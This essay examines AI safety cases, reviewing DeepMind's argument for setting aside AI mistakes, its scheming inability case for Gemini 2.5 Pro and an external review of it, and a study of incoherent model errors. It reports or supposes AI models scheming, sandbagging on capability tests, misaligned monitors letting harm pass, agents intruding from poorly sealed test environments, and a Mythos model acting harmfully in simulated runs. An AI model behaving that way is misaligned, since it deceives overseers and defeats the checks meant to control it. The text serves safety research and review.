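These cases bear on an older argument about whether "accident" and "misuse" are useful categories. In a 2023 essay, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that the split neglects structural causes, such as competition that pushes developers to take known risks. When a company releases a system despite a known danger, nobody has misused it, but "accident" makes the outcome sound like a technical mistake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already proposed structure as a third category in *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019).

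The history of Mythos 5 illustrates this objection. Anthropic trained one version of the model with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time it had little evidence that the exercises helped, so the decision was hardly reckless. But it was still a trade between safety and usefulness, and neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes it.

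Speed also contributed. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. CrowdStrike made a similar trade-off when it chose to send certain files to every customer at once, because customers want protection against new attacks within hours.

The reply to Krueger is that distinguishing accidents from attacks still helps people choose safeguards, whatever its faults as a way to assign blame. A checksum protects against noise but not against forgers, and vetting staff doesn't prevent relay failures. The cases here only partly support that reply, because the cause people would name first often leads them to choose the wrong safeguard.

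| Case | Likely label | Safeguard the label suggests | Safeguard that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Accident | More testing of files | Sending the file to a few machines first |
| Knight Capital | Accident | Checking installations | A limit on total orders |
| Davis-Besse | Attack | Guarding against saboteurs | Closing the contractor's route, installing the fix |
| WebKit | Accident | None, as a chance match is so unlikely | A hash that resists deliberate collisions |
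| Anthropic's tests | Accident | Correcting the setting | A verified seal, and live monitoring that can stop a run |
| OpenAI's tests | Accident or misalignment | Retraining the model | Isolation that withstands a capable attacker |

The suggested safeguards are mostly worth having. More testing might have caught CrowdStrike's file, and a second person checking Knight's servers could have spotted the missing code. But WebKit needed protection designed to stop attackers to prevent an accident, and OpenAI needed it against its own models. The distinction between accident and attack gives engineers better guidance when they apply it to each step instead of the whole event. For Anthropic's tests, they would ask how often a connection is left open by mistake, then what a determined searcher could do with it, and finally whether anyone had knowingly accepted the risk. The last question concerns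 Krueger's structural causes and is usually for managers to answer, since they can delay a release or pay for more checks.

Some safeguards don't depend on the answers. A limit on Knight's total orders would have stopped a software error, a thief or a trading program that had found a way to raise its score. The terminal could fit each hoist with a switch that cuts the power unless a person on the ground holds it down, as long as no radio message or software can override the switch.

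## Reviewing the argument that severe harm from AI needs an adversary

When Google DeepMind plans for severe harm, it concentrates on deliberate causes and sets AI mistakes aside. Its published reasons come close to an attack-only claim about AI in general and are detailed enough for an outsider to check. In 2025 its researchers also published a related argument about a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an outside team reviewed that argument in 2026.

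### DeepMind's reasons for setting mistakes aside

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways AI could cause severe harm into four areas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches highly skilled people on a wide range of tasks.

| Area | What happens | Who is the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user |
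| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend | The AI |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | Nobody |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems cause harm together, with no single one at fault | Nobody |

An example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. DeepMind's plan covers misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which one company can't create. The argument for leaving out mistakes goes roughly like this:

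1. Where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk.
2. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
3. They should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones.
4. Where attacks are plausible, there are already defences against them, and these should also be enough to prevent harm from mistakes.
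5. Severe harm is therefore significantly less likely to come from AI mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. An AI doing scientific research might invent a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI where the stakes are extreme. They suggest reducing the risk further by keeping AI out of such situations, having a separate system check each action before it takes effect, and expanding deployment in stages.

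### Checking the premises

The conclusion is a comparison, so it could be true even if AI mistakes were very dangerous, as long as misuse and misalignment were worse. Shah and colleagues were writing a research plan, and a comparison is enough for deciding where to put research effort. A safety case needs more than a comparison, but the argument doesn't support the stronger claim that AI mistakes will not cause severe harm.

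The second premise depends on what counts as severe. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the threshold for society to decide. They say that permanently destroying humanity would count, and that any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, would not. Excluding regular harms makes the premise partly true by definition, because if human mistakes regularly caused some kind of disaster, that kind of disaster would no longer count as severe. Shah and colleagues concede some of this when they say that the good record partly reflects how high the threshold is.

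In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, without any attack on the plant, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. It is unclear whether this contradicts the claim that severe harm without an adversary is "extremely unlikely", because the argument includes no figure for how much harm counts as severe or how often such an event can happen and still be extremely unlikely.

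The third premise is about how well safety practices work, but the amount of harm also depends on how often they are needed. Suppose people make a billion high-stakes decisions a year and one in 100 billion leads to severe harm, which is one disaster per century. If AI systems are equally reliable but make 100 times as many decisions, there will be one disaster a year. Copies of a model can also fail on the same input at the same time, which human staff rarely do.

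This premise is also somewhat at odds with the rest of DeepMind's plan. Shah and colleagues reject an "observe and mitigate" strategy for severe harms because waiting for the first one would be too dangerous. Yet much of ordinary safety practice improved that way, as engineers investigated accidents and changed their designs. Engineers can do hazard analysis before an accident happens, so the premise may still hold, but they have far less experience with AI than with boilers or aircraft.

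The fourth premise is the weakest, because defences against attackers don't stop an authorised sender from making a disastrous mistake. A wrong route instruction on a railway can be authentic, and the CrowdStrike outage came from software that customers had installed to stop attackers.

### What counts as knowing

The argument also depends on the distinction between mistakes and misalignment. In DeepMind's definition, an AI "knows" about a harm if the reason for its output lies in the system or its training and could in principle be predicted from them, even if the AI couldn't state that reason. An AI makes a mistake if it jokes about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, whereas a loan-assessment system that has learned to reject applicants from minority groups is misaligned.

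Most engineers would call the loan system defective. It has no plan and isn't an adversary in the way a burglar is. DeepMind defines misalignment to include many such defects, so its category of mistakes is fairly small and consists mainly of harm that the AI caused because it lacked information or ability. So even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that severe harm requires someone or something trying to cause it.

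This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the argument in a safety case, where a learned bias would normally belong in the accident half. With invented numbers, a testable version might be:

> During its first year of use by 2,000 engineers at one company, the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident with losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths, counting every cause except a person's deliberate act.

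The claim that severe harm from AI needs an adversary would need evidence about bad training, missing information, wrong settings and machine search, because none of these is a person's deliberate act. DeepMind's argument covers only some of them.

### The inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which is when an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out its structure:

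- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

If H stands for severe harm, S for the stealth and A for the awareness, the argument is

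H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The developer also has less to prove, because it only has to show that the model lacks one necessary ability, not that the model has good intentions.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 90% confident that it lacks the awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the reviewer can be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one. But if a single flaw in the testing could make both judgements wrong, the figure might be only 90%. Suppose the reviewer is also 70% confident that severe harm needs both abilities. The argument then supports about 69% confidence in its conclusion if the judgements are independent, and 63% if the lower figure applies. Perfect tests would raise either figure only to 70%, so the reviewer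 should spend most of the time on the claim that harm needs both abilities.

That claim rests on an unstated assumption about oversight. The required level of stealth comes from an analogy with employees. Ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill. But if the company checks the AI's work less carefully than an employee's, a less skilled model could cause the harm, and the inability argument would fail even though the model had not changed. Barrett and colleagues noted on their first reading that the text presents an inability argument but also relies on human oversight, which belongs to a different type of safety case.

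They also object that the argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities. The guidance they follow discourages arguments that need only one of two claims, because in practice reviewers often need both to be confident enough. They recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. This would help if one set of tests turned out to be wrong, but not against harms that require neither ability.

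### What six reviewers found in four person-months

The review team had six members, who each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. One member, Robin Bloomfield, also co-wrote the 2013 paper on security-informed safety. Before the project began, DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim, and it later had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

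Barrett and colleagues found that the argument left several basic things undefined:

- It didn't say how much harm is severe.
- It didn't say whether "the model" included the tools, memory and monitoring software around it.
- It covered "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- Its diagram claimed that the model could not cause severe harm, while the text was about severe harm through scheming, and the abstract said "almost certainly incapable".

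The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so they criticized it for lacking a hazard log, a numerical risk target and other documents that a research paper wouldn't normally contain. That standard may be too strict, and they acknowledge that the gaps reflect the state of the field. But the model card, Gemini 2.5 Pro's public description, cites the argument, so readers could reasonably take it as part of the reason the model was safe to release.

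### Two counterexamples and two bars

The reviewers chose the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading failure as cases of severe harm that happened without great stealth. They argued that the important factors in both were privileged access and the failure of ordinary controls. They used these examples to challenge one claim in DeepMind's diagram: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm."

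Whether the examples refute this claim depends on the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind hadn't set one, so Barrett and colleagues took theirs from a New York law and British government guidance. They counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. An appendix to the review also mentions Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid huge bets behind fictitious trades.

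| Event | Size | Reviewers' bar | DeepMind's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone | Met | Probably not met |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | Not met | Not met |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9 billion | Met | Probably not met |

Knight Capital lost less than half the amount that the reviewers' own test requires, so it isn't a counterexample, though it is a good example of weak controls.

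The CrowdStrike outage clearly passes the reviewers' test, but it is much harder to argue that it significantly harmed humanity. Even if the worldwide loss was ten times the British one, that would be $20 billion, less than two hours of the world's economic output, and most businesses recovered within days. DeepMind could therefore accept every fact about the outage and keep its claim, but only by stating a bar well above $2 billion. Readers would then know that the safety case doesn't cover harm on the scale of the outage. Whether DeepMind's definition of significant harm included the outage or excluded it, having one would be better than leaving the term undefined.

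The outage is a strong counterexample for a reader who accepts the lower bar. Nobody at CrowdStrike was hiding anything, and the automated checker would have passed the faulty file no matter who wrote it. A misaligned AI with the same access could have caused the same damage without being especially good at hiding what it was doing. The example doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had such access, which is one reason the reviewers wanted to know what "internal deployment" meant.

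Barrett and colleagues also worked out their own routes to severe harm. In one, a researcher tests an AI agent in a badly sealed environment and gives it a privileged account and an open internet connection. They judged that stealth and situational awareness would help the agent cause harm but weren't necessary. The review is dated April 2026, and three months later AI companies began to disclose intrusions that had started in a similar way. Those intrusions did far less damage than either threshold for severe harm requires, so they are evidence that intrusions can start this way but not that they lead to severe harm.

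### Defeaters that nobody answered

The review lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind's own researchers had already identified. They had noted, for example, that an AI can act faster than its supervisors, that it may get more opportunities to do harm than an employee would, and that a company might save money by supervising it less. This is unusually candid for a developer, but DeepMind neither answered these defeaters nor estimated the risk they left, and it still expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

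Readers can mistake a defeater that the author has admitted for one that the author has dealt with. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the safety case estimate the risk for each remaining defeater and explain why that risk is acceptable.

The reviewers also judged that the 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests, because nine checked in different ways whether a model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the specific behaviour tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. For each claim, they asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered with categories such as "weak confirmation" instead of numbers, because the probabilities needed to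 calculate numbers were highly subjective.

The safety case also extended only to immediate successors of the model within four months, so it had lapsed well before the review appeared. Barrett and colleagues point out a deeper problem with any such limit. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful, so the developer is trying to build the abilities that the argument assumes the model lacks. A crane manufacturer, by contrast, has no such reason to make its receivers easier to fool.

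### Failures that look like industrial accidents

If AI mostly fails by accident, DeepMind's decision to set mistakes aside looks worse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose two programs are each meant to set a container down on a mark. The first always sets it down 20 centimetres to the left. The second sets it down 20 centimetres to the left half of the time and 20 centimetres to the right the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 400 square centimetres, but the first program's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

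For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

It is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all from 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve.

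In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but considerably more incoherent. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and those results were very noisy. In the search task, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance.

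Hägele and colleagues take this as some evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. On this view, mistakes are a growing share of the problem, and DeepMind's plan leaves them out.

But the same finding supports DeepMind's premise that ordinary safety practice works on mistakes. Engineers have long dealt with random errors by repeating a task and comparing the results. If a model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time at random, the majority of three independent answers is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a question, asking three times doesn't help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion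 to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They add that this is often impractical for actions in the real world. Some actions, such as dropping a load from a crane, can't be repeated and averaged.

### Why a high share of variance says little about danger

Critics of the study answered that a share of the error tells us little about how dangerous a model is. The simplest case shows why. Suppose a model either passes or fails a single check, and passes with probability p. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

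error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

So the error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that behaves well in 999 runs out of 1,000 and causes a disaster in the other one scores 0.999, which is close to the maximum. It gets this score whether the disaster was a random slip or a plan that the model carried out at the first good opportunity.

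The measure can even rank models in the wrong order for safety. In Anthropic's simulated version of its 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If all the remaining runs count as passes, their incoherence scores are 0.18 and 0.67, so the safer model is rated more incoherent.

The formula suggests that the main result isn't obvious, although some critics also called it that because models make more slips on harder tasks. On a single check, a model that fails more often gets a lower score. If the score rises on long tasks, the failures must be concentrated on things that the model sometimes gets right. Somebody who sees a long task succeed once therefore can't assume that it will succeed the next time.

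The researchers replied that they had meant to measure the type of error, not how often it occurs, and they revised their summary to make this clearer. They also warn that a model may consistently pursue a bad goal if its developer has trained it to. Their method, which they caution needs tasks with a known right answer, can't detect a hidden goal.

A safety case can therefore use error-incoherence to choose protection layers, but not as an accident rate or as evidence that a model isn't scheming. When most of the error is variance, repeating a task and comparing the results is a sensible precaution. When most of it is bias, the check has to come from something that doesn't share the model's errors, such as a physical limit on the hoist.

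### Can a safety case deal with an adversary?

Some AI safety researchers have a more basic doubt about whether safety cases suit adversarial settings at all. The method developed to deal with hazards that, unlike attackers, can't look for a route that the author left out of the case.

If the possible adversary is an AI model, it also produces much of the evidence. A model could deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model without the ability fails the test 95% of the time, and a model that has it and tries its best fails 10% of the time. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the ability is missing can be about 90% confident after seeing a failure. But if a model with the ability would hide it and also fail 95% of the time, the reviewer's confidence should stay at 50%.

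Barrett and colleagues criticize DeepMind for admitting that sandbagging was possible and then treating the test results as reliable. Shah and colleagues had discussed the problem a month before the inability argument appeared. They suggest drawing out a model's abilities by several methods and comparing the results, since some methods are harder to resist than others. A model can undermine trial-and-error training by not trying the behaviour the trainers want, but training on worked examples is much harder to resist.

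They also expected that inability arguments might soon stop applying because models would become too capable. They proposed moving next to control arguments, in which the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider and argues that the safeguards would stop it from causing harm. To test this, a red team instructs or retrains the model to attempt harm, and the developer checks whether the safeguards catch it. The safety case then depends less on the model being aligned. However, the safeguards may include other AI models, which might let the harmful action pass if they are misaligned too. Shah and colleagues suggest using weaker but more trustworthy models as monitors.

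The best reply to the general doubt comes from the nuclear industry, which for decades has made structured arguments about attackers by fixing a design basis threat and showing that the plant can defeat it. Nobody can describe the attacker as precisely for AI. A nuclear regulator can specify the number of intruders and their weapons, but how capable a misaligned model would be is often what is in dispute, and the answer changes with each new version.

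A safety case can still be useful here if its claim is modest. Evidence can support the claim that a red team that controlled the model could not get past these safeguards in 60 days, but concluding that the model could not cause severe harm also requires an argument that the red team was good enough. Shah and colleagues say much the same about misuse. Red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, they say, but relating this to the overall risk needs more research.

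Barrett and colleagues would also require evidence about the organisation, because tests of a model can't show whether the company will keep supervising it. They want to know who controls changes to the model, who can veto a deployment, and whether anyone has checked that the test software is sound, since a model that helps to write that software could weaken it.

A developer could avoid the word "safe" and publish a list of routes to harm with an estimate for each. This would give less false assurance, but somebody would still have to decide whether to deploy the model, and the reasoning from the list to that decision would itself be a safety case.

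### A checklist for reviewers

Before reading the developer's argument, a reviewer should write down a few ways the system could cause the harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend this because people find it hard to think of other routes once they have seen someone else's list. The checks below start with those that take the least effort. Many of the problems in DeepMind's argument were visible on a first reading, and the reviewers note that with closer contact they could have sent it back early and asked for what was missing.

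1. **Definitions.** Find the amount of harm that the claim covers, in money, deaths or both. Find out which version of the system it covers, with which tools, and who will use it. If the claim mentions an adversary, check whether that includes a badly trained AI with no plan. If any of this is missing, return the safety case before assessing the evidence.
2. **Counterexamples.** Look for a real event in which the harm happened without the thing that the safety case calls necessary. Compare its size with the bar in the safety case, and not only with a bar of your own. An event that falls between the two is a reason to ask the author for a clearer definition, but it doesn't refute the claim.
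3. **Defeaters.** List the reasons why each step might be wrong, beginning with the step that says what the harm requires. Include the ones that the author has already admitted. Each needs an answer, or else an estimate of the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted it.
4. **Independence.** Ask what single fact would make several pieces of evidence wrong at once. It might be a model that hides its abilities, a set of tests that all measure the same thing, or a monitor that believes the model's own account of what it is doing. Then work out the overall confidence again, counting evidence that could fail together only once.
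5. **Expiry.** Check that the safety case lapses when the model, its tools, its users or its supervision changes, as well as on a fixed date. If the argument depends on an ability that the developer is trying to improve, ask for the test score at which it stops applying, and for the name of the person who will withdraw the model when it reaches that score.
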